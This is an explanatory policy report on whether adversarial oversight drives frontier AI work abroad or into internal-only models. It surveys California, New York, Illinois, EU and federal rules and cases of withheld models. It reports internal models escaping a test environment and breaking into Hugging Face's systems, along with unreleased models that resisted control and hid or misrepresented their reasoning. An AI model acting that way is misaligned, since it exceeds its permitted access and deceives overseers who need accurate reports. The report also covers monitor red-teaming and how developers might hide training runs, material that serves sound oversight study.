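# Does adversarial oversight push AI development abroad or behind closed doors?

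## What does it mean for oversight to displace AI development?

Artificial intelligence (AI) oversight is when outside bodies, or overseers, check the work of companies that build AI systems. Overseers include regulators with legal powers, government institutes that test models, auditors and independent evaluators. Most of the debate about oversight concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

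Some proposals for oversight rely on what a company volunteers, while others treat the company as a likely adversary and would force it to give outsiders access. A common objection to adversarial oversight is that it will displace the work, either to a country with laxer rules or to a part of the company that outsiders don't inspect. If the objection is right, an overseer who presumes deception could end up seeing less than one who relies on goodwill.

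### Who the overseers are and what they can look at

Some overseers have legal authority. New York's RAISE Act, for instance, requires large frontier developers to register with the state's Department of Financial Services (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*). Government institutes mostly work by agreement with developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits that testing with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. Private evaluators such as METR and Redwood Research do similar work under contract or by invitation. Auditing is newer. The Illinois bill SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

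Documents such as safety policies, incident reports and minutes of decisions are the easiest evidence for a developer to hand over, and also the easiest to tailor to the people who will read them. Staff can tell an interviewer how far practice departs from those documents. Anyone with an account can use a released model, so users, researchers, journalists and competitors all produce evidence about it whether or not the developer helps. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only when the developer lets them, usually through an API, an interface for sending a model requests and receiving its answers.

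Computing facilities matter because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, which a company would struggle to attribute to other work. Brundage and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which an auditor tracks how a company used its computing power and checks whether the known projects account for it. A large unexplained remainder would suggest an undisclosed training run. They warn that this is technically difficult, and that less demanding audits will have to trust the company's figures.

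Most outside testing so far has gone through the API. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two exceptions, in which evaluators worked inside a developer with something like an employee's access. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Those investigators still could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

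An overseer's visibility is how much of the relevant work it can observe and check. Visibility is separate from compliance, which is how well the work follows the rules, so an overseer may see everything a reckless developer does and very little of what a careful one does. Work is declared if the developer has told the overseer that it exists, and undeclared otherwise. An overseer may have excellent access to every declared project and never learn of an undeclared one in the same building.

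### Adversarial and cooperative oversight

Scholars of regulation drew this contrast long before AI. In *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, Gunningham (2015) describes a "deterrence" strategy that he calls "accusatory and adversarial". The regulator looks for violations, establishes guilt and punishes, assuming that profit-seeking firms obey costly rules only when they expect to be caught and harshly punished. He contrasts this with "advice and persuasion", which works through negotiation, information and education and keeps the threat of enforcement in the background.

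In adversarial oversight of AI, overseers assume the developer may deceive them, so they rely on compelled access, independent checks and penalties. In cooperative oversight, they rely mainly on what the developer chooses to disclose and the access it agrees to give.

The adversarial kind bundles together suspicion, intrusiveness and severity, and these can vary separately.

Suspicion concerns what the overseer accepts as evidence. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, which run from least to most suspicious. At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they rely mostly on direct evidence gathered over months but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and they could miss an undisclosed training run. At the third, they should catch major undisclosed runs, provided the compute accounting is good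 enough. At the fourth, they would catch even fairly small hidden runs by a company determined to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

Intrusiveness is the amount of access the overseer demands, from a quarterly summary to having its staff work in the developer's office. Severity is the size of the penalty. Kwon and Casper list fines scaled to revenue, a ban on releasing products until the company shows that its internal systems comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent them.

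The assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI were highly intrusive, but both companies agreed to them and the evaluators had no power to fine anyone. A legislature could instead accept a one-page declaration without inspecting anything and impose a ruinous fine if the declaration were false. Suspicion can also increase on its own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do, which changes what counts as evidence without giving auditors more access. Oversight can also offer rewards instead of penalties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies should receive protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. In practice, suspicion and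 intrusiveness tend to rise together, because overseers who doubt a company's claims need more access to check them.

The split matters because each ingredient gives a developer a different reason to move its work. Intrusive inspection threatens the trade secrets even of companies that follow the rules. Severe penalties matter most to a company that expects an overseer to find a violation, or that cannot tell what the rules require. A suspicious overseer makes honest developers prove their claims, but also makes hiding less likely to succeed. Evidence that companies move their work to avoid large fines would therefore not show that inspections have the same effect.

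Research on other industries does not settle whether adversarial or cooperative oversight works better. Gunningham reports that deterrence can backfire by provoking a "culture of regulatory resistance". He also reports that it works better on small organisations than on large ones, which is discouraging for AI, where the firms are few and very large. But he finds that advice and persuasion "may prove disastrous" with firms that are not inclined to comply, and that letting lawbreakers go unpunished can discourage better-behaved firms. Britain has debated whether AISI should become a regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) relays the argument that regulatory powers would hamper the institute's collaboration with companies. It suggests keeping AISI as a separate source of expertise that informs an independent regulator, which would put cooperative access in one body and coercive powers in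 another.

### Three routes out of sight

Oversight displaces AI development when it causes developers to move work to a place or form that the overseer sees less well. A company that opens a laboratory abroad to be near good engineers doesn't meet this definition, because oversight didn't cause the move. A company that moves a project because of a new rule but reports on it as fully as before doesn't meet it either, because the overseer sees the work as well as it did before.

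One way oversight can displace AI development is by leading a developer to train or run its models in another jurisdiction. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the belief that safety oversight puts a prohibitive drag on development, and cites OpenAI's warning as an example of that belief. *From Turing to Tomorrow* treats the risk as more serious for Britain, whose limited market gives a company less to lose by leaving.

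A developer can also stay where it is and deploy its systems internally. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system only within the organisation that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for the evaluator Apollo Research, gives a similar definition (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). A system that writes the company's own code or runs its experiments is internally deployed if no outsider can use it. The remaining route is to train a model and never release it at all.

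Internal deployment and non-release overlap heavily, but a model is unreleased if outsiders can't get it, whether or not its developer uses it. An unreleased model may write code for a thousand engineers every day, or a handful of people may run tests on it without anyone relying on its output. Kwon and Casper count a system as deployed once it is functioning, performing tasks and generating value, and as still in development before that. They concede that the line is hard to find, because a model can move gradually from experiment into daily reliance without any moment that clearly counts as deployment.

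A model in daily use inside a laboratory and one sitting idle look the same from outside, but they carry different risks. The model in use may have write access to the company's code and permission to launch training runs, so it matters most to an overseer worried about what AI systems are doing inside the laboratory. An overseer who wants to know the technology's current capabilities has as much reason to ask about the idle model.

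Both inward routes are attractive because they may let a developer avoid legal duties. Many duties depend on a release trigger, a rule under which obligations begin when a developer sells a model, publishes it or gives outsiders access. A model kept internal may never meet that condition. The internal–public gap is the difference, in capability or in time, between a developer's best internal model and its best released one. If this gap widened, more of the frontier would be beyond the reach of public testing, but we could not tell from the gap alone why it had widened.

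### Deterrence, delay and market withdrawal

Oversight can change what developers do without displacing their work. If a company cancels a planned training run because it cannot meet a safety requirement, and nobody takes up the project elsewhere, the requirement has deterred the project. The overseer sees less development only because less is happening. Whether the safety is worth the lost project is a separate question from whether anyone hid their work.

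Delay means that development continues but release comes later. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and that the company finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. They attribute the Voice Engine delay to the company's own caution, so a long wait does not prove that a regulator caused it. Delay is also hard to identify while it lasts. Five months after GPT-4 became available internally, nobody outside OpenAI could have known whether the company planned to release it later or keep it internal.

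Market withdrawal means a company does not sell a product in one region. For example, a developer might offer a new assistant in the United States but not in the European Union. Europeans then cannot use the assistant, and a European regulator may lose legal authority over it. But the developer still trains the same model in the same place, so this should not count as development moving abroad. American users and researchers can also still test the model.

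### The claim, link by link

People who design strict oversight take displacement seriously too. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early-warning system for frontier AI, lists "innovation drag and shadow AI" among seven ways its own scheme could fail. According to the stronger claim that adversarial oversight defeats itself, oversight makes visible work more burdensome, developers shift to less visible work, and total visibility ends up lower than it would have been under cooperative oversight.

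Audit fees are probably a minor part of the burden that oversight places on developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level, $1 million or more at the next, and several million a year at the top two. By comparison, Stix and colleagues cite an estimate of $40 million for training GPT-4, which was released in 2023. A developer would not relocate a laboratory over fees of that size. Charnock and colleagues discuss heavier burdens, including leaks of intellectual property, the discovery of improprieties that bring legal or reputational trouble, and staff time taken from other work.

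These burdens must also fall more heavily on visible work than on hidden work, or developers would gain nothing by moving. Ball would regulate the whole firm, including every model it develops for internal or public use. Under such a rule, keeping a model inside the company would not reduce its legal burden unless the company also broke the law by concealing the model. Evidence for this link therefore has to compare the burdens a developer faces when it works openly with those it would face if it hid the work.

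Showing that oversight has displaced AI development requires evidence of how developers behaved. The best evidence would be a before-and-after comparison in which developers under a new rule moved work and similar developers outside it did not. Motive would be hard to establish, because companies have commercial reasons to keep a strong model to themselves whatever the law requires. Kwon and Casper expect firms to arrange their activities to keep their advantages under regulation, and warn that the most capable systems may remain internal if oversight concentrates on release. Their view is reasonable, but it is inferred from incentives. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, an article on regulation in general, analyses the strategies of enforcers and firms as evolving together, so a comparison made a year after a law takes effect could overstate or understate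 displacement.

Both of those links could hold and the conclusion about visibility could still be false. A strict overseer might lose sight of some projects but learn far more about the ones that stay, and detect a few of those that moved. Testing the conclusion requires estimating what the strict overseer knows about declared work, how much undeclared work exists, and what a cooperative overseer would have learned in the same circumstances. The amount of undeclared work is the hardest to estimate, though whistleblowers, incidents, late disclosures and compute accounting reveal some of it.

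The cooperative baseline can miss work in the same way. An overseer that relies on consent sees only what the developer agrees to show, and on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, audits at the two lower levels can miss an undisclosed training run. A cooperative overseer may therefore accurately report excellent access to every project it knows of, without knowing what share of the company's work those projects make up.

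## What can the law see of a model that is never released?

As of December 2026, California imposes the clearest legal duties on developers that keep a model to themselves. The state requires large developers to send it regular summaries of the risks of internal use, and New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal models, but its text is open to dispute. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. Even where a duty exists, the overseer mostly receives the developer's own account and cannot check it against the model.

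Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, the California and New York laws and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026, and found the same three gaps in all of them. It is often unclear whether internal use counts as a regulated activity. Developers assess their systems at set times, but an internal system can change daily. Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist.

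### What three American states receive

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's legislature passed a rather different bill, the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul approved it only on condition that it be amended. The amendment became law in March 2026 and, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California".

New York's law defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, according to National Law Review's compliance guide, *New York RAISE Act*. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's law has largely the same scope, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. A company therefore comes under these laws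 by training a big enough model, even if it never releases the model.

Both statutes require a developer to publish a transparency report on each new model it deploys, and both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer therefore does not have to publish this report on a model that only its staff use.

Kwon and Casper point to four further duties for large developers that concern internal use and are nearly identical in the two laws. The company's published safety framework must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review its assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Its incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use. Every quarter, it must send the regulator a confidential summary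 of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Neither statute defines "extensively". Kwon and Casper note that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how deeply the company builds it into other systems or how far it relies on the results. A company could work with a model for months and claim that it was still experimenting. The vagueness may matter a little less than it seems, because the quarterly summary is a separate duty, which Kwon and Casper describe without that qualifier. But a company that reads "extensively" narrowly can still put off the review, and the summary's usefulness depends on the quality of the assessment behind it.

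The summaries also do not have to include developers' test results, methods or logs. Each company writes its own criteria for when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be capable of much more, but the company does not have to disclose this if it judged each small change immaterial. The next quarterly summary would still come due, but the company would decide how to describe the changes.

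Incident reports give the states more specific information. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But these reports cover only failures, so they don't tell a regulator about a model that works as its developer intends, even if it outperforms everything on the market.

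New York and California would also learn of a silent company in different ways. New York requires large developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the filing every two years. The portal is already open, and the deadline is 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California has no register and relies more on insiders. It requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to update the employee who made the report each month on the investigation. Its whistleblower protections apply to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices that a supposedly experimental model is in wide use may not qualify. New York's law has no equivalent whistleblower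 provisions.

Kwon and Casper found nothing in either statute that would let the state verify a developer's summary. New York has since launched a research centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review the safety frameworks that companies submit. That should give officials more expertise. But safety frameworks describe a company's procedures, and even an expert could read one without learning what a particular internal model can do.

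Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 with requirements similar to those of the other two states. It also requires annual compliance audits by outsiders, starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview of the new rules for the law firm Baker McKenzie. The auditors could be the first outsiders with a statutory reason to ask how a company handles its internal models. How much they find will depend on what counts as compliance and on how far they trust the company's list of its own projects.

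The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws base oversight on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None is very adversarial. The regulator accepts a company's own summary, nobody inspects the premises, and New York's fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, found that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. If developers are already keeping their best models in-house, harsh state regulation is unlikely to be the reason.

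### Does the EU AI Act cover internal models?

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a model joined to the software, tools and permissions that let someone use it. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to a company that places a system on the EU market or puts one into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, the article refers only to placing them on the market. On a quick reading, a developer that never sells its model has no obligations under the Act for that model.

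Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that this reading is probably wrong. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". No payment is required, and the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between employees and customers. A company that gives its staff in Dublin an in-house coding agent has therefore arguably put a system into service.

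Pistillo then extends his argument from the system to the model. He argues that a bare model is of little use to a developer. To write code or run experiments, it needs computing power, access to files and permission to act, and a company that supplies these has built a system. Under Recital 97, a provider that integrates its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. If so, the company takes on the duties for general-purpose models on the day its staff start using the system.

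Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose that it would make little sense to cover a narrow in-house tool while exempting internal general-purpose models, which are more capable and worry legislators most. He considers a more direct argument too, that any use in a company's own business counts as placing on the market. The European Commission's guidelines give this some support by listing a model "used for internal processes" as an example of market placement. But he finds this argument less persuasive because it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and nearly erases the difference between marketing a system and putting it into service.

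The main argument depends heavily on Recital 97. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and they can guide a court's interpretation but cannot override the articles. Pistillo relies on that principle when he rejects a broad research exemption that Recital 109 might suggest. A developer could use the same principle against his argument, by claiming that Recital 97 stretches "placing on the market" beyond the articles.

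Recital 97 also says that the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes that are not essential" to providing a product or service to third parties, and the use does not affect people's rights. This sentence, which Pistillo quotes in a footnote, seems to be the best counter-argument available to developers, but its reach depends largely on what counts as "essential". Suppose a model writes a large part of the code for a company's next commercial release. The company could say that its engineers would have managed without the model. The Commission could reply that the product would then have been different or taken another year. A model that helps choose whom to hire would more clearly fall outside the exemption, because that use affects people's rights.

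#### The research exceptions

A developer could also argue that an internal model is outside the Act under Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which a company "specifically developed" them and put them into service. The exemption could be very large, since developers use their strongest internal models for AI research.

Pistillo reads the AI Act's exemption for scientific research narrowly. He takes the words "specifically" and "sole" to suggest a model that a company built for science and uses for nothing else. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately, and subjects it to the Act once the company puts the resulting system into service. Since the Act defines neither kind of research, he borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled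 conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop a product and can run at factory scale.

Applied to AI, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the failure, or one they build to understand how neural networks compute. It would not cover a system that makes the company's chips run more efficiently or fixes problems in the company's training process.

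Pistillo raises several objections to his own analogy. Scale is a poor test because plenty of pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also an unreliable test, because a discovery from basic research may end up in the next commercial model. He also leaves open what happens when a company puts a general-purpose model inside a system built only for science. The article exempts "AI systems or AI models", which might mean that only one of the two has to qualify. If so, a developer could give its strongest model a research-only interface and claim the exemption.

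Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a company markets a system or puts it into service. Pistillo sees no conflict with his main argument, because internal use is itself a way of putting a system into service and so ends the exclusion. He concedes that it is unclear which activities come before that point. This gives a developer that wants to stay outside the Act an incentive to keep calling its use of a model "testing".

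A model that a company trains and leaves idle is outside the Act even on Pistillo's reading, because nobody has built it into a system.

#### What the Commission would receive

The Code of Practice sets out how signatories can meet their duties for general-purpose models. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes its processes at a high level, and a Model Report on each covered model, with test results and a description of what the model can do. The report must also explain how the company has used the model to develop or evaluate other models, which is what an overseer of internal deployment would most want to know.

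Signatories owe the Model Report when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for internal-only systems the Commission mainly gets the general framework, along with reports of serious incidents, which signatories must file at any stage of a model's life. If Pistillo is right about Recital 97, internal use counts as placing a model on the market, so signatories should owe the full report for internal models too. The Commission could therefore receive either some of the most detailed disclosure in any of these laws or almost nothing about the same unreleased model, depending on the meaning of one sentence in Recital 97.

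The Commission has had powers to enforce the general-purpose model rules since August 2026. It can ask for further documents, but it has to know what to ask for. Developers also have much discretion under the Code. They set their own risk tiers and need to reassess a model only when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" their earlier safety case.

The Act also has a geographic limit, since a provider must put the system into service in the EU. An American company that keeps an internal model away from its European staff would probably not meet that condition. It might still come under Article 2(1)(c), which applies when someone in the EU uses a system's output. Pistillo's example is a company that runs a research system abroad and shares the findings with employees in Europe. Such use would be hard to trace, because a research finding in an email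 may contain no sign of the model that produced it.

Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question, and it was still open four months later. Andrš (2026) returned to it in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* after OpenAI said that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. She writes that such models "may still fall under" the Act and that companies can't assume otherwise.

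### Federal proposals and a secret framework

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the Department of Energy deeper access than the state laws give overseers. Developers of advanced AI would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) whenever the department asked. The duty would begin with development, so a company training a very large model for its own research would arguably have to comply, as long as that research counted as use in interstate or foreign commerce.

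The bill's ban would apply much later. It would prohibit a company from deploying a system without complying, and "deploy" here means releasing the system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. According to Kwon and Casper, this leaves no way to enforce the duty when a company keeps its system internal. Such a company would be breaking the law if it ignored the department's request, but the ban would not deter it unless it planned a release.

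The department would also have to know whom to ask. Kwon and Casper describe the problem as circular. A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then demands information, then judges compliance. With an internal system, jurisdiction depends on the amount of computing power, the system's capabilities and how the company uses it, but the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has jurisdiction. In their view, a company could run a powerful internal system for years in violation of the bill, and nobody would find out unless an employee came forward or the company eventually released it.

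The difficulty of finding companies seems somewhat overstated for today's frontier, because there are few of them and they are famous. Finding their systems is a more serious problem. From New York's register, the state will learn that a company trains frontier models, but not which models it runs internally or what they can do. An official who asks about "all advanced systems" has to accept the company's view of what counts as a system, and an official who asks about a particular one must already have heard of it. The register could become more useful for finding companies if the cost of training falls and less prominent ones cross the threshold.

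Congress had not passed this bill or any of its rivals by late November 2026. One rival, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, could affect the state laws. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which is roughly what the three state laws cover. In November, Trahan proposed a different version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The choice between the versions matters for internal models because the quarterly summaries exist only in state law.

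The White House has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a framework for reviewing powerful models, which officials finished by their 1 August deadline. The order asks companies to share previews of new models with the government before releasing them to the public, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Because the request is tied to public release, it does not cover models that a company has no plans to release.

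The administration had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials showed it to a selected group of technology companies. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter from more than 25 organisations asking for its release, partly because officials had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The public therefore has no way of knowing whether the framework includes anything about internal models.

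The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, covers more of a model's life. The signatories promised controls during training as well as deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. The Accord should therefore cover internal models. But the audit reports go to the company's own board, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal means of enforcement. There is also no record to judge yet. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board review by the end of January.

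Older law may be more useful to the government than any of this. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. The agency could obtain records about an internal model this way without waiting for a release. But officials need some reason to suspect misconduct before they investigate, so investigations cannot replace regular reporting.

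### One model, followed for a year

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in California in December 2026. The developer already sells other models in New York and the EU, and it has signed the Code of Practice. It decides not to release the new model, and only its employees use it throughout 2027.

Suppose a company gives an unreleased model to twenty researchers in January and calls this a test. Under Article 2(8) of the AI Act, the company can say that its duties haven't begun, and under the state laws it can say that its use isn't yet extensive. By March, five hundred engineers write code with the model every day. At some point in between, the use stopped being a test and became extensive, but no outsider saw this happen, and any date the company gives comes from its own records.

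California receives its first quarterly summary that spring. If the company has been conscientious, the summary describes how it assessed the danger of a model evading its controls and what it concluded, but the state doesn't receive the tests themselves. In the summer, engineers let the model launch training runs by itself. This is probably the most important change of the year. Whether it requires a new disclosure depends on criteria the company wrote, and the autumn summary might cover it in a page or a sentence.

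In December the company replaces the model with a successor that the model helped to build. The company has published a general safety framework, but no law in California, New York or Washington required it to publish a report on this model. Illinois auditors begin work in 2028, and the records they examine may be those of a model no longer in use.

The outcome depends partly on where the employees work. The table compares two versions of the year, one in which staff in New York and Dublin also use the model and one in which the company keeps the model and everything it produces in California.

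| Overseer | Staff in New York and Dublin also use the model | Only staff in California use it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Quarterly risk summaries; critical incidents within 15 days | The same |
| New York | Registration; quarterly risk summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | Registration because of the company's other models; possibly nothing about this one |
| European Commission | A detailed Model Report if Pistillo is right; otherwise the general framework and serious incidents | Probably only the general framework and serious incidents |
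| US federal government | Nothing that the law requires | Nothing that the law requires |

New York's position in the last column follows from the scope of the RAISE Act, which covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The company could get from the first version to the second by changing which employees can log in, without moving a laboratory or any staff. California would lose nothing, because the model is there in both versions, but the Commission could lose the most detailed document in the table.

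If Congress had passed the Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy could have demanded the model's weights in February, but only if it knew by then that the model existed. The company could have refused without putting a release at risk, because it had never planned one.

### What a release trigger rewards

Legislators have good reasons to tie duties to release. A release has a date, which makes it easy to tell whether a company reported on time. Release is also when outsiders can start to misuse a model or suffer from its faults. And a rule that covered every internal experiment would burden a great deal of harmless research, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge.

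But the trigger imposes the legal burden when a developer shares its model. Suppose a company can either sell a model or use it only to speed up its own research. If selling it brings a public report, outside scrutiny and perhaps a government review, while internal use brings four confidential summaries, the law makes internal use slightly more attractive. The difference is small under present state laws, and the revenue a company gives up by not selling a strong model will usually far outweigh it. The trigger is more likely to affect the decision when the company is already undecided, or when it is choosing between releasing now and in six months.

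A ban on release gives companies a stronger incentive to keep models internal than a reporting duty does. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a company whose model could not satisfy the government would lose the right to sell it, but the ban would not stop its engineers from using it. The models that most alarmed overseers would then be the most likely to stay inside the company, where they may run with fewer safeguards than public products.

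Release triggers also give a company a reason to keep two versions of a model. It can release the weaker one, file a complete and honest report on it, and keep the stronger one for its staff. The overseer's file could then look complete and contain only true statements, yet omit the stronger version.

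## Why do developers keep their strongest models inside?

Developers who have explained why they kept a strong model from the public have mostly cited safety. None of the best-documented cases shows a company withholding a model to escape oversight. But governments have interrupted public access, most clearly in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to switch off two models for almost three weeks. Some researchers argue that delays like this widen the gap between internal and public models, because work inside the company continues.

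### Models that stayed inside

Companies held models back before any of today's frontier AI laws existed. Stix and colleagues cite GPT-4, which OpenAI kept inside the company for six months. They also cite a claim, based only on what one Anthropic employee told a journalist, that Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

The 2026 cases involve much stronger models. Anthropic first deployed a version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the blog AI Futures Notes. The model drew attention for its cybersecurity skill about six weeks later, in April. Mint reported in *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* that Anthropic said then it did not intend to make the model generally available, and gave access only to selected organisations through the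 Project Glasswing programme.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as a Mythos-class model made safe for general use. The public therefore waited fifteen weeks from the first internal use of Mythos, while Anthropic's chosen partners waited about six. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to only a few partners.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra as the successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In late September it abandoned the release because the new model had done worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, did go on sale. OpenAI launched a replacement for the abandoned model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra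 and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports.

Some models have become famous without being available outside the companies that developed them. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) describes an Anthropic mathematician who used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other mathematical proofs. Outsiders could read the proofs but could not test the models.

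### How large is the gap?

Outsiders cannot measure the gap directly. The closest thing to an estimate comes from OpenAI, which published part of its internal record on 22 November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains the figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures cover pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across an enormous body of writing.

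The measure is log-perplexity. Testers take text that the model has not trained on and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a test of *N* tokens, log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

A lower figure means better prediction. On OpenAI's test text, a fixed sample of its own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that the company began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics when it moved to a model that scored about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 40% with GPT-4 and 47% with the later model.

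Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test and got 0.819, which it placed in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI was selling in July. By this rough comparison, the mathematics model was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by around 0.06, about three-quarters of the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gap in any particular month was probably different, since OpenAI may not have had the mathematics model in July and released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

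In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. OpenAI therefore seems to have had a better model in-house even in the week it launched its best public one.

Log-perplexity is a poor guide to how much that difference matters. By thezvi's reading, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same, though they came almost three years apart. OpenAI's products improved greatly in those years, mainly because of training done after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason at length makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. He also expects small improvements to bring larger gains as scores approach the lowest level possible. Two models with slightly different scores could therefore differ greatly in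 what they can do. OpenAI did not convert the difference into months, and Anthropic had published no equivalent figures when thezvi wrote.

### The debate over internal-only models

Mills's article, which Axios published on 24 November, is the main evidence that developers are considering a permanent gap. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. They said some of the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and others had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it.

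People in and around the two companies were therefore debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes another option, in which a company keeps the model itself but sells access through products for business, science or mathematics. Customers would benefit from the model's work, but outsiders would find it much harder to learn what else it could do.

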